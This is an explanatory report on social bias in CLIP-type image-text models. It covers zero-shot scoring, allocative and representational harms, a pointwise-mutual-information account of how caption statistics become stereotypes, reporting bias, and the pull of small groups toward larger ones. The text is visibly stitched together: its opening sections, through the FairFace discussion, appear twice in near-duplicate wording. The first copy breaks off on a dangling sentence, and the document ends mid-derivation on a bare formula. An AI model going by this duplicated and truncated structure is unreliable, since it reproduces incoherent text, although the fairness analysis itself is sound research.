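# Social bias in CLIP and similar image-text models, and how it leads to harm

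## What CLIP is, and what is meant by bias and harm

CLIP (short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of image-text models that the AI company OpenAI released in 2021. Given a picture and a piece of text, a CLIP model computes a number for how well the two match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the models on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with text that people had already written beside it rather than a label made for training. From this text a model can learn what a crane looks like, but also what people online tend to associate with women, men and people of different races. Researchers who study social bias in CLIP want to know how many of those associations it has learned, where they appear when it is used, and who is harmed as a result.

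### From a list of words to a label

A CLIP model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase into another list of the same length. Each list is an embedding. It helps to think of an embedding as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Both encoders produce arrows in the same space, so one can compare a photograph with a sentence directly, by the angle between them. Cosine similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP first scales every arrow to length 1, after which the cosine is just the sum of the products of matching entries:

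cos(x, y) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d

The directions acquire meaning during contrastive pretraining, which pulls matching pictures and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To collect the pairs, OpenAI drew up about 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The cap spreads the collection over many subjects but does not affect how the captions describe each one.

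Nothing in this training involves a fixed set of categories, and that is what made CLIP unusual. Most image classifiers before it could only choose among the labels on which somebody had trained them. With CLIP the user writes the labels down, usually inside a stock phrase such as "a photo of a …", and the text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding. The program then takes the cosine between the picture and each phrase, multiplies it by a scale factor s, and converts the results into percentages that add up to 100 with a function called the softmax:

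p(label k) = exp(s · cos_k) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos_j)

This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no further training. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP chose the right label 76.2% of the time, matching an older network trained on 1.28 million of ImageNet's own examples.

CLIP multiplies the cosines by a scale factor of about 100 before the softmax, which makes very small differences decisive. Suppose a photograph of somebody in a white coat has a cosine of 0.25 with the label "doctor" and 0.23 with "nurse". Scaling turns these into 25 and 23. The softmax depends only on the difference between them, so "doctor" gets 1/(1 + e⁻²), or roughly 88%, and "nurse" gets the remaining 12%. A gap of 0.01 between the cosines would have given 73% and 27%, and a gap of 0.05 would have given the winner more than 99%. The model learns the scale during training. It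 starts at about 14, where cosines of 0.25 and 0.23 would have given 57% and 43%, and Radford and colleagues had to cap it at 100 to keep training stable.

The percentages also depend on which other labels are in the list. Adding "surgeon", with a cosine of 0.26, lowers "doctor" from 88% to 26% for the same image. If the list contains only "thief" and "criminal", CLIP will assign one of them to any face. Radford and colleagues write that "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result". They call the choice of labels "class design" and count it, along with the training data, among the sources of bias. The wording of the labels also affects the results. The word "boxer" alone could mean an athlete or a breed of dog, and putting the label into "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points.

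### Where CLIP-type models are in use

Search is the most direct application, since a program can rank any collection of pictures by their cosine similarity to a typed query. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has built its own model of this type, described in *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It was trained on about 890 million pictures, and the company uses its embeddings in dozens of production systems, including those behind the home feed, search and related-image suggestions. To choose the training data, the engineers used OpenAI's original 2021 model to score how well each picture matched its text, and discarded every pair below a threshold. CLIP is now also used to select training data in this way. A developer could build a content filter by scoring pictures against a list of unwanted descriptions and blocking any that score above a cut-off.

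Only some image generators use CLIP. A generator has to turn the user's prompt into numbers, and early ones such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did this with a CLIP-style text encoder. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift away from these encoders, first to T5, a model trained on text alone, and more recently to general language models and vision-language models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium still uses two CLIP text encoders as well as T5, while Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 Klein use models from Alibaba's Qwen family instead (*Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, 2026). In FLUX.1, T5 supplies the word-by-word detail and CLIP supplies a single summary of the whole prompt (*FullFlow*, 2026). Designers have some reason to keep a CLIP-type encoder, because in the *i1* experiments a recent one did worse on its own than the T5-type encoders, but adding it to one of them improved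 the scores.

Most chat models that accept pictures take the other half of the system, the image encoder, and connect it to a language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that most modern models of this sort still build on a pretrained visual encoder, and uses SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type model from Google, as its representative case. SigLIP 2 encoders also took the first nine places when *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked encoders by average score on eleven tests. New chat models therefore typically use a descendant of CLIP and seldom CLIP itself, so a finding about the 2021 model may not apply to a 2026 product.

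Even this dependence may not last. Four of the five models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) have a separate vision encoder, whose pretraining the company does not describe, but the fifth has none and takes in patches of the raw picture. Chen and colleagues extrapolate from their training runs that encoder-free designs will catch up at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, about a thousandth of what recent flagship models use, though considerably later for tasks that depend heavily on vision, like captioning. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) finds that in small models the encoder mainly helps with the arrangement of things in the picture, and above all with reading text. Dropping the encoder would remove one way for CLIP's associations to enter a chat model, but the web's associations could still enter, because encoder-free models also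 learn from captioned pictures. The data that Ge and colleagues used included two large collections of web captions.

### Bias, and the sorting of people into groups

In this report, "bias" means a systematic difference in how a model places, labels, ranks or depicts people according to their social group, where the task gives no good reason for the difference. This is the social sense of the word, which the researcher Kate Crawford discussed in a 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo. She pointed out that in machine learning "bias" usually refers to errors in estimation, or to a sample that contains too many or too few of some population.

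A model can be biased in the social sense even when it is statistically accurate. If most of the nurses in a country are women, a model that places "nurse" closer to pictures of women than to pictures of men may have estimated the statistics correctly. But it will still tend to label a woman in a white coat as a nurse when she is a doctor, which is a bias in the social sense.

Biases also differ in where they show up. Intrinsic bias is a difference in the embeddings themselves, for instance a cosine with "nurse" that is 0.02 higher for photographs of women than for comparable photographs of men. Extrinsic bias is a difference in the results of a task, for instance the share of women doctors whom a classifier labels as nurses. The doctor-and-nurse arithmetic shows how a small intrinsic difference can become a large extrinsic one, but this does not always happen. If the list of labels also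 contains "person in a white coat", with a cosine of 0.30, that label gets about 99% of the probability, and the 0.02 difference between "doctor" and "nurse" no longer affects the outcome.

Comparing groups requires first sorting people into them, which is difficult to do from photographs. Much of the research on CLIP uses FairFace, a set of face photographs sorted by appearance into two genders and seven races. Radford and colleagues also used it, but wrote that race and gender classifications have inherent problems and that the set leaves out entire large demographic groups, in effect erasing them. They said they adopted its categories to allow comparison with earlier work, not to endorse them. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that a classifier may appear to assign gender perfectly, even though this is impossible because gender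 cannot be determined from a face.

What follows for the evidence is, I think one must admit, somewhat awkward.

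## What CLIP is, and what is meant by bias and harm

CLIP (short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of image-text models that the AI company OpenAI released in 2021. Given a picture and a piece of text, a CLIP model computes a number for how well the two go together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the models on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with text that people had already written beside it rather than a label made for the purpose. A model can learn from these pairs what a crane looks like, and also which associations with women, men and people of different races are common on the web. Researchers who study social bias in CLIP want to know how many of those associations it has learned, where they reappear, and who is worse off as a result.

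### From a list of words to a label

A CLIP model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase into another list of the same length. Each list is an embedding. It helps to think of an embedding as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Both encoders produce arrows in the same space, so one can compare a photograph with a sentence directly, by the angle between them. Cosine similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP first scales every arrow to length 1, after which the cosine is just the sum of the products of matching entries:

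cos(x, y) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d

The directions of the encoders' vectors acquire meaning only through contrastive pretraining, which pulls the vectors of matching pictures and captions together and pushes those of mismatched ones apart. To collect the matching pairs, OpenAI drew up about 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. This cap spreads the collection over many subjects but does not affect the content of the captions for any one subject.

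Nothing in this training involves a fixed set of categories, and that sets CLIP apart from the usual image classifier, which can only choose among the labels on which somebody trained it. With CLIP the user writes the labels down, usually inside a stock phrase such as "a photo of a …", and the text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding. The program then takes the cosine between the picture and each phrase, multiplies it by a scale factor s, and converts the results into percentages that add up to 100 with a function called the softmax:

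p(label k) = exp(s · cos_k) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos_j)

This is called zero-shot classification because it takes no further training. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP chose the right label 76.2% of the time, matching an older network trained on 1.28 million ImageNet examples.

The scale factor turns very small differences between cosines into large differences in probability. Suppose a photograph of somebody in a white coat has a cosine of 0.25 with the label "doctor" and 0.23 with "nurse". CLIP multiplies both by about 100, giving 25 and 23, and the softmax depends only on the difference between them. "Doctor" gets 1/(1 + e⁻²), or roughly 88%, and "nurse" gets the remaining 12%. A gap of 0.01 between the cosines would have given 73% and 27%, and a gap of 0.05 would have given the higher-scoring label more than 99%. The model learns the scale during training. It starts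 at about 14, where cosines of 0.25 and 0.23 would have given 57% and 43%, and Radford and colleagues had to cap it at 100 to keep training stable.

The percentages also depend on which labels are in the list. Adding "surgeon" with a cosine of 0.26 lowers "doctor" from 88% to 26%, though the picture and its embedding stay the same. If the only labels are "thief" and "criminal", CLIP will assign one of them to any face. Radford and colleagues write that "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result". They call the choice of labels "class design" and count it among the sources of bias, along with the training data. The wording of the labels also affects the results. "Boxer" alone could mean an athlete or a breed of dog, and putting the label into "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points.

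### Where CLIP-type models are in use

Search is the most direct application, since a program can rank any collection of pictures by their cosines with a typed query. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this type that Pinterest, the image-sharing site, built and trained on about 890 million pictures. The company uses the model's embeddings in dozens of production systems, including those behind the home feed, search and related-image suggestions. CLIP can also help select training data. Pinterest's engineers used OpenAI's original 2021 model to score how well each picture matched its text, and they discarded every pair that scored below a threshold before training their own model. A developer can build a content filter in a similar way, by replacing the job titles with a list of unwanted descriptions and applying a cut-off score instead of choosing the best match.

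Image generators vary in whether they use CLIP. A generator has to turn the user's prompt into numbers before it can draw anything, and early ones such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did this with a CLIP-style text encoder. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift away from this, first to T5, a text-only language model, and more recently to general language models and vision-language models. Some newer generators still use CLIP alongside T5. According to *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium encodes each prompt with two CLIP text encoders as well as T5, while Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 Klein use models from Alibaba's Qwen family instead. In FLUX.1, T5 supplies the main stream of text and CLIP supplies a single summary of the whole prompt (*FullFlow*, 2026). There is some reason to keep a CLIP-type encoder. In *i1*'s experiments, a recent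 one did worse on its own than the T5-type encoders, but adding it to one of them improved the scores. A larger connection between a single strong encoder and the generator could improve them more.

Most chat models that accept pictures connect the image encoder from a CLIP-type model to a language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that most modern models of this sort still build on a pretrained visual encoder, and uses SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type model from Google, as its representative case. SigLIP 2 encoders also took the first nine places in a ranking by average score on eleven tests in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). The encoder in a new chat model is therefore more likely to be a later CLIP-type model than the original CLIP, so findings about the 2021 model may not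 hold for a 2026 product.

This dependence may not last. Four of the five models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) have a separate vision encoder, whose pretraining the company does not describe, but the fifth has none and takes in patches of the raw picture. Chen and colleagues extrapolate from their training runs that such encoder-free designs will catch up with models that have encoders at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, about a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses, though considerably later for tasks like captioning that depend heavily on vision. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) found that the encoder in small models mainly contributes information about how a picture is arranged, above all the ability to read text in it. Dropping the encoder would remove one way for CLIP's associations to enter a chat model, but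 the web's associations would still get in, because encoder-free models also learn from captioned pictures, and the training data of Ge and colleagues included two large collections of web captions.

### Bias, and the sorting of people into groups

In this report, "bias" has its social sense of a systematic difference in how a model places, labels, ranks or depicts people according to their social group, where the task gives no good reason for the difference. The word also has a long-standing technical meaning in machine learning, where it usually refers to errors in estimation or to a sample that contains too many or too few of some population. Kate Crawford pointed out this technical meaning in a 2017 keynote on social bias, reported by Gizmodo.

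A model can be unbiased in the technical sense and still be socially biased. If most nurses in a country are women, a model that places "nurse" closer to pictures of women than of men may have estimated the statistics correctly. But it will still tend to mislabel a woman doctor in a white coat as a nurse.

Bias can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic bias is a difference in the embeddings, such as a cosine with "nurse" that is 0.02 higher for photographs of women than for comparable photographs of men. Extrinsic bias is a difference in the results of a task, such as a classifier labeling a larger share of women doctors than men doctors as nurses. The arithmetic above shows how a small intrinsic difference can become a large extrinsic one, but this doesn't always happen. If the list of labels also contains "person in a white coat", with a cosine of 0.30, that label gets about 99% of the probability,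 and the 0.02 difference between "doctor" and "nurse" no longer affects the outcome.

Comparing groups requires first sorting people into them, which is difficult to do from photographs. Much of the research on CLIP uses FairFace, a set of face photographs whose compilers sorted people into two genders and seven races by how they look. Radford and colleagues also used it, but wrote that race and gender classifications have inherent problems, that the set leaves out large demographic groups and so in effect erases them, and that they adopted its categories to allow comparison with earlier work, not to endorse them. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that a system may appear to assign gender perfectly, but that no system can, because the link between gender and appearance is unstable and contested.

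When CLIP scores 96% on gender in FairFace, the score measures how often it agreed with the people who labelled the photographs. These perceived labels are well suited to testing whether a model treats faces differently according to how they look, since the model has only the pixels to judge a face by. They are a poor guide to how members of a group fare, and they leave out non-binary people entirely. The Chicago Face Database, another common test set, uses self-reported race and gender, which removes the guessing but still leaves a short list of fixed categories.

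### Two kinds of harm

A difference between groups is not in itself a harm. To describe how it becomes one, most researchers use terms from *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly denies a group a resource, opportunity, service or liberty, such as a loan, a job interview or freedom from arrest. Representational harm lies in how a system depicts, describes or omits a group, whether or not anyone loses a resource as a result. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), by Suresh and Guttag, adopted both terms in its account of how harm can arise at different stages of building and using a system. In her keynote, according to the notes published as *bias i*, Crawford described allocative harms as immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, and representational harms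 as long-term, diffuse and difficult to formalise. A shift in how people regard a group mostly leaves no record, unlike a refused loan.

Crawford divided representational harm into types, which later researchers have revised. Stereotyping applies an over-general belief to a group, as when a tagging system labels pictures of women doctors "nurse". Correct tags can also stereotype. Katzman and colleagues cite systems that tend to tag men by profession and women by appearance. Denigration, which they call demeaning, presents a group as less worthy of respect. An insulting label does this openly, while tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" does it less obviously. Erasure leaves out a group or its belongings, as when a system fails to apply "person" to people in hijabs. According to notes that Packt published, Crawford's talk listed failure to recognise a group separately, but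 Katzman and colleagues include it in erasure. They add reification, which means treating social groups as natural, fixed and visible. Avoiding one of these harms can make another more likely. A developer who removes all gender labels avoids reifying gender but risks erasing women from pictures where their gender matters, such as a photograph of a suffragist march.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), the most systematic of the later taxonomies, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks. It keeps the original two categories and adds others. It splits allocative harm into loss of opportunity and economic loss, and treats quality-of-service harm, in which a system works worse for some groups than for others, as a separate category.

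Authors disagree about what makes a depiction harmful. Katzman and colleagues emphasize its effects, since tags shape what people believe about a group and thereby the group's standing in society. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, hold that a depiction that misrepresents a group's standing or worth is harmful whatever its effects. They use a separate term, aspirational harm, for depictions that narrow what people can imagine becoming, which even accurate and flattering ones may do. If the harm lies in changed beliefs, someone has to show that a demeaning label changes them, whereas on Fazelpour and Magnani's view the label does harm as soon as a system produces it.

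The line between representational and allocative harm is not always clear. When the Google Photos app tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas", nobody was denied a loan or a job. Katzman and colleagues use the case as an example of demeaning, and they observe that neither the tag nor the picture would have been objectionable in isolation. The pairing was offensive, especially given the long history of comparing Black people to apes. The app also failed to label the photo correctly, which fits what Shelby and colleagues call quality-of-service harm. That failure could even be called allocative, since a service is a sort of resource, though the loss seems trivial compared with the insult.

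Suppose a recruiter with a thousand applicants' photographs types "a photo of a software engineer" into a search tool and looks at the first twenty results. Women's photographs score 0.01 lower on average. Because the tool ranks photographs by cosine similarity, women become scarcer at the top, and the ranking doesn't show how small the gap was. Women miss interviews as a result, which is an allocative harm. The same results also reinforce a stereotype of what an engineer looks like. Fazelpour and Magnani make the same point about a language system that links "computer scientist" with men, which both reinforces a stereotype and drops women from a hiring pool by misclassifying them as teachers. Such overlap is common, and Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they coded. The distinction is therefore useful for classifying effects, but not systems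 or even single outputs, because one output can cause both types of harm.

Allocative harm also depends on the recruiter, who decides which applicants to reject. A recruiter who read every application regardless of the search tool's ordering would do no allocative harm with it. This fits a general observation by Katzman and colleagues that people do not typically use computer vision systems to allocate opportunities or resources, so these systems are less prone to allocative harm than software for lending or hiring. But CLIP makes less typical uses easy. Radford and colleagues themselves noted that a user can give it pictures from a department store and ask it to pick out the shoplifters. Even then, somebody has to act on the output, for example by stopping the person at the door.

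### From caption to harm

The notes from Packt have Crawford placing representational harm at the root of allocative harm. That may well be right, but it is a claim about causes, and for CLIP the path from a web caption to a person harmed involves at least four such claims:

1. From data to embedding: the associations in web captions reappear as differences between embeddings.
2. From embedding to output: those differences change the labels, search results, pictures or answers that a system produces.
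3. From output to decision: a person or an institution acts on a biased output, and somebody loses something by it.
4. From output to belief: people who see biased outputs come to think differently about a group, or about themselves.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. As the white-coat example showed, an intrinsic difference can fail to affect the output. It may also fade when a developer trains a chat model on top of the encoder or combines CLIP with T5. A biased output, in turn, may come mostly from the developer's list of labels rather than from the embeddings. The third and fourth claims are independent of each other. A recruiter can overlook an applicant without changing any opinion about women, and someone who never hires anyone can still absorb the stereotype by scrolling past a page of male engineers.

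Researchers have to argue in each case that a measurement bears on a particular harm. Katzman and colleagues sorted the existing methods for testing image taggers into five families and found that each could be used to measure any of their four types of representational harm. There is also reason not to take the fourth claim for granted, though it is perhaps the easiest to assume. Drawing on earlier research, Fazelpour and Magnani report that disparities in a system's outputs do not reliably predict how people's beliefs will change. The effect also depends on who those people are and what they thought beforehand.

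## Theory: why matching images to captions stores stereotypes

Mathematics can partly explain how associations in web captions enter CLIP's embeddings. The formula that CLIP's training minimises implies that a perfectly trained model would score any picture and caption by how strongly the training data associate them. Such a model would reproduce the associations in its training captions because that is the best way to match pictures to captions.

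### The training loss

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch the model computes the cosine between every picture and every caption, about a billion numbers in all, of which only 32,768 belong to genuine pairs. Training then works like a very long multiple-choice test. Given a picture, the model has to pick out its caption from all the captions in the batch, and given a caption, it has to pick out the picture. With N pairs in the batch, xᵢ and yᵢ for the i-th picture and caption, and s for the scale factor, the loss is

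L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(s·cos(xᵢ, yᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(s·cos(xᵢ, yₖ)) ) + ln( exp(s·cos(xᵢ, yᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(s·cos(xₖ, yᵢ)) ) ]

Each fraction is the softmax probability that the model gives to the right answer. A model that always gave the right answer 100% would have a loss of zero, and one that gave every option the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4. Any visible clue that makes the right caption easier to find lowers the loss, whether or not the clue is a legitimate one, and this includes the apparent gender or race of the person in the picture.

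### From the loss to a measure of association

Suppose somebody knew all the statistics of the web and took this test. They see a picture x and N captions. One caption came with the picture, and the others came from elsewhere at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption yⱼ is the genuine one is proportional to p(yⱼ | x), the chance of that caption given the picture, times the chance of drawing all the other captions at random. Dividing by the chance of drawing every caption in the list at random, which is the same for each candidate, leaves

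P(yⱼ is genuine) = r(x, yⱼ) / Σₖ r(x, yₖ), where r(x, y) = p(y | x) / p(y) = p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))

The ratio r is how often the picture and the caption occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. A common caption such as "photo" may often accompany x and still have a ratio near 1, because it accompanies other pictures about as often.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these true ones. The model's probabilities come from a softmax over s·cos, so for a given picture exp(s·cos) has to be proportional to r. Taking logs, s·cos must equal ln r plus some number that may depend on the picture but not on the caption. The other half of the test, from captions to pictures, requires s·cos to equal ln r plus a number that may depend on the caption but not on the picture. Both can hold only if the extra number is the same constant C for all pairs:

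s·cos(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] + C

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is zero when a picture and a caption occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, positive when they do so more often, and negative when less often. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proves the result in these steps and states that it also holds for the loss used in SigLIP, which treats each pair separately. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) gives the same optimum, restating an earlier proposition.

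The proofs assume unlimited data, encoders flexible enough to produce any set of scores, and training that finds the best solution, none of which holds for real models. A cosine must lie between −1 and 1, and a few hundred dimensions cannot hold every association on the web separately, so a trained model can only approximate the ideal scores. Uesaka and colleagues show that if no score is off by more than Δ, the loss of a simple classifier built from the embeddings changes by at most 2Δ. But nobody knows Δ for a real CLIP model, so the theorem is best read as describing the direction in which training pushes the scores.

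### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 captioned photographs of people, 450 show women and 550 show men. The word "nurse" appears in 100 of the captions, 85 of which belong to photographs of women.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all photographs | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| Share with "nurse" expected by chance | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Actual share with "nurse" | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| Actual divided by expected | 1.89 | 0.27 |
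| PMI (natural log of the ratio) | 0.64 | −1.30 |

The two scores differ by 1.94. At a scale of 100, that is a difference in cosine similarity of only about 0.02, but it gives odds of about 7 to 1. An ideal model matching the caption "nurse" to either a photograph of a woman or one of a man would assign a probability of about 87% to the photograph of the woman.

A search tool uses only the order of the scores, so its results can exaggerate the proportions in the training data even when the model has learned them correctly. If gender were the only relevant difference between a set of portraits, a search for "nurse" would rank every woman above every man, although 15% of the nurses in the training data were men.

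The gap of 1.94 is the log of the ratio between the share of women's photographs with a "nurse" caption (18.9%) and the share of men's (2.7%). The number of women in the data therefore has no effect on it. Copying 100 of the women's photographs at random, along with their captions, would bring both groups to 550 but leave the gap unchanged. To close it, the data would need about 104 photographs of men with "nurse" captions instead of 15.

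Gupta and colleagues derive a related result about filtering. Suppose a company screens pictures and captions by separate criteria, and a caption's chance of passing does not depend on its picture, nor a picture's chance on its caption. Then every PMI shifts by the same constant and all the associations survive. Removing blurry pictures might come close to this. LAION-400M's compilers also discarded pairs with a CLIP cosine below 0.3. The result does not cover that filter, because it scores picture and caption together, and it could well favour pairs that fit the associations the filtering model already had.

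The example simplifies by treating all photographs of women as interchangeable, but the ideal score depends on the whole picture. If a man is wearing a nurse's uniform and a badge, his caption is probably about as likely to say "nurse" as a woman's would be, so his gender adds little. Gender matters most in a plain portrait, which gives few other clues to the person's job. An ideal model would therefore stereotype mainly when the picture is ambiguous, or when people write different captions for pictures that are alike except for the person's gender.

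### How closely trained models follow the rule

Some indirect evidence suggests that real models come close to the theory. Gupta and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP with a model trained on LAION data and found that the two largely agree on the cosines between pictures and texts. We would expect this if the scores depend more on the statistics of the web than on the accidents of a training run. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, used CLIP's scores as estimates of the ratio r. They trained a new model, giving more weight to pictures with a high estimated ratio for a phrase such as "A photo of pets". Early in training, it beat an unweighted model by 2 to 8 percentage points at recognising pet breeds. They had to lower the scale from almost 100 to 10 to avoid numerical overflow, so the experiment shows that the scores are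 useful as ratios but does not test the exact formula.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Qu and Xie computed the PMI of pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, then generated about 200,000 pictures, each combining an ImageNet object with something else. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M had to name the ImageNet object. Its accuracy rose with the pair's PMI (correlation 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation presumably relates averages over many pictures, since the model gets any single picture either right or wrong, so the 14-point difference better indicates the size of the effect.

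Low-PMI pictures might be harder to generate well, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of a second object onto real photographs. The correlation fell to 0.75 and the gap to 10 points, which is still substantial given that the pasted picture covered at most a tenth of the image. Larger models did little better on the generated pictures, where the gap was 13.4 points for the largest model and 14.8 for the smallest.

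This result is worrying for social bias. When an object is clearly visible, an ideal model would have little need to consider what usually appears with it. Real models still do, so they may place an image of a woman in a surgeon's gown further from "surgeon" than the ideal score would. However, Qu and Xie tested objects, not people, and their measure relates words to words, while the theorem relates pictures to captions.

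### What captions leave out

PMI depends on what people write, and people don't write down everything they see. Researchers call this gap between text and reality reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard example, that the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe" because nobody needs to be told that people breathe. The paper explains this habit using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which say that speakers try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who photographs a cat and a dog writes "a cat and a dog", without mentioning which is on the left or that there are no parrots.

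Kamath and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-2B for words about position, number, negation and time, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions actually describe a spatial relation and 1.7% a count, while the word "black" appears in 3.2%. Neither more data nor translated captions from other languages fixed the models' weakness in these skills. That makes sense, because the people who wrote the added captions also tend to leave these details out.

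Whether a caption mentions a person's race depends on whom the writer regards as the norm. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, searched the captions of COCO, a widely used set of photographs that annotators described in their own words. The annotators named the race of people who appeared Black 0.54% of the time and of people who appeared white 0.03% of the time, a ratio of 18 to 1. About a quarter of the captions that called somebody white also mentioned a person of another race. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) describes the same pattern among Dutch and German annotators, who with few exceptions called somebody white only to contrast them with another person in the picture. It suggests that white is the default in these countries, but also that annotators mention race because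 they have to find something to say, since an employer may reject a description that is too general.

The habit also appears in the text that models write. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that the models often use the word "Black" when describing Black people but do not call white people white or Caucasian.

Suppose the training data include 1,000 photographs of doctors, 900 of them white and 100 Black, and the captions mention race for 20% of the Black doctors and 1% of the white ones. Then 20 captions say "Black doctor", nine say "white doctor" and 971 say just "doctor". Someone counting these phrases would conclude that there are about twice as many Black doctors as white ones. But the caption is just "doctor" for 99% of the white doctors and only 80% of the Black doctors. The difference in PMI is ln(0.99/0.80), or about 0.21, so an ideal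 CLIP model would place "doctor" slightly closer to the photographs of white doctors, by about 0.002 in cosine similarity. Given the caption "doctor" and one photograph of each, it would assign a 55% probability to the white doctor's photograph and 45% to the Black doctor's.

Most of this small effect depends on the invented 20%. At the rates Zhao and colleagues measured in COCO, the difference in PMI shrinks to 0.005, which is far too small to matter. Reporting bias explains quite well why racial words become associated with Black people and hardly ever with white people. It explains a white default in plain words like "doctor" or "person" only if people on the web mention race much more often than COCO's annotators did. They may, since COCO's captions did not come from the web, but that would need measuring. Researchers have separately tested whether CLIP has such a default by examining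 the embeddings themselves.

Models can sometimes learn things that captions leave out. Kamath and colleagues note that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", yet image-text models handle such cases well, because they learn the colour words from other objects and the banana's colour is visible in the image. A model might likewise apply a racial term learned from one kind of picture to another, though "white" is harder because it usually describes an object, such as a coat or a wall.

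### What happens to small groups

Group size has not mattered so far because PMI divides it out. In the doctors example, the shortage of Black doctors did not by itself put them further from the word "doctor". But this holds only if the model can produce the ideal scores. When it can't, its errors are likely to be larger for small groups, because a group that makes up 1% of the data contributes only about 1% of the loss.

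In *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, Maity, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that contrastive training moves a small group's embeddings towards those of a similar, larger group. None of their experiments used CLIP or captions. Their image models learned to match a picture with an altered copy of itself, and their text model did something similar with sentences.

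For a controlled test, they took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally large classes, and cut one class to 1% of its size before training. They then measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between that class and each of the others, and divided it by the same distance in a model trained on the full data. A ratio below 1 means that the classes moved closer together. The lowest ratio was 0.78, for cars and trucks when they cut the cars; it was 0.83 when they cut the trucks instead. Deer moved towards horses (0.85) and aeroplanes towards ships (0.89), perhaps because aeroplanes and ships both tend to appear against blue backgrounds. The paper calls this "collapse", which is a rather strong word for distances that shrink by at most about a fifth.

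Their explanation uses a stochastic block model, a simple way of generating random networks. Each item belongs to one of K groups, and group k makes up a share πₖ of the data. Any two items are linked with a probability αₖₗ that depends only on their groups k and l, and a link means that training treats the items as a matching pair. Theorem 3.2 of the paper says that as the data grow without limit, all items in a group end up with one and the same embedding hₖ, and that these embeddings minimise

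−Σₖ πₖ · [ Σₗ πₗ αₖₗ (hₖ·hₗ/τ) / Σₗ πₗ αₖₗ ] + Σₖ πₖ ln Σₗ πₗ exp(hₖ·hₗ/τ)

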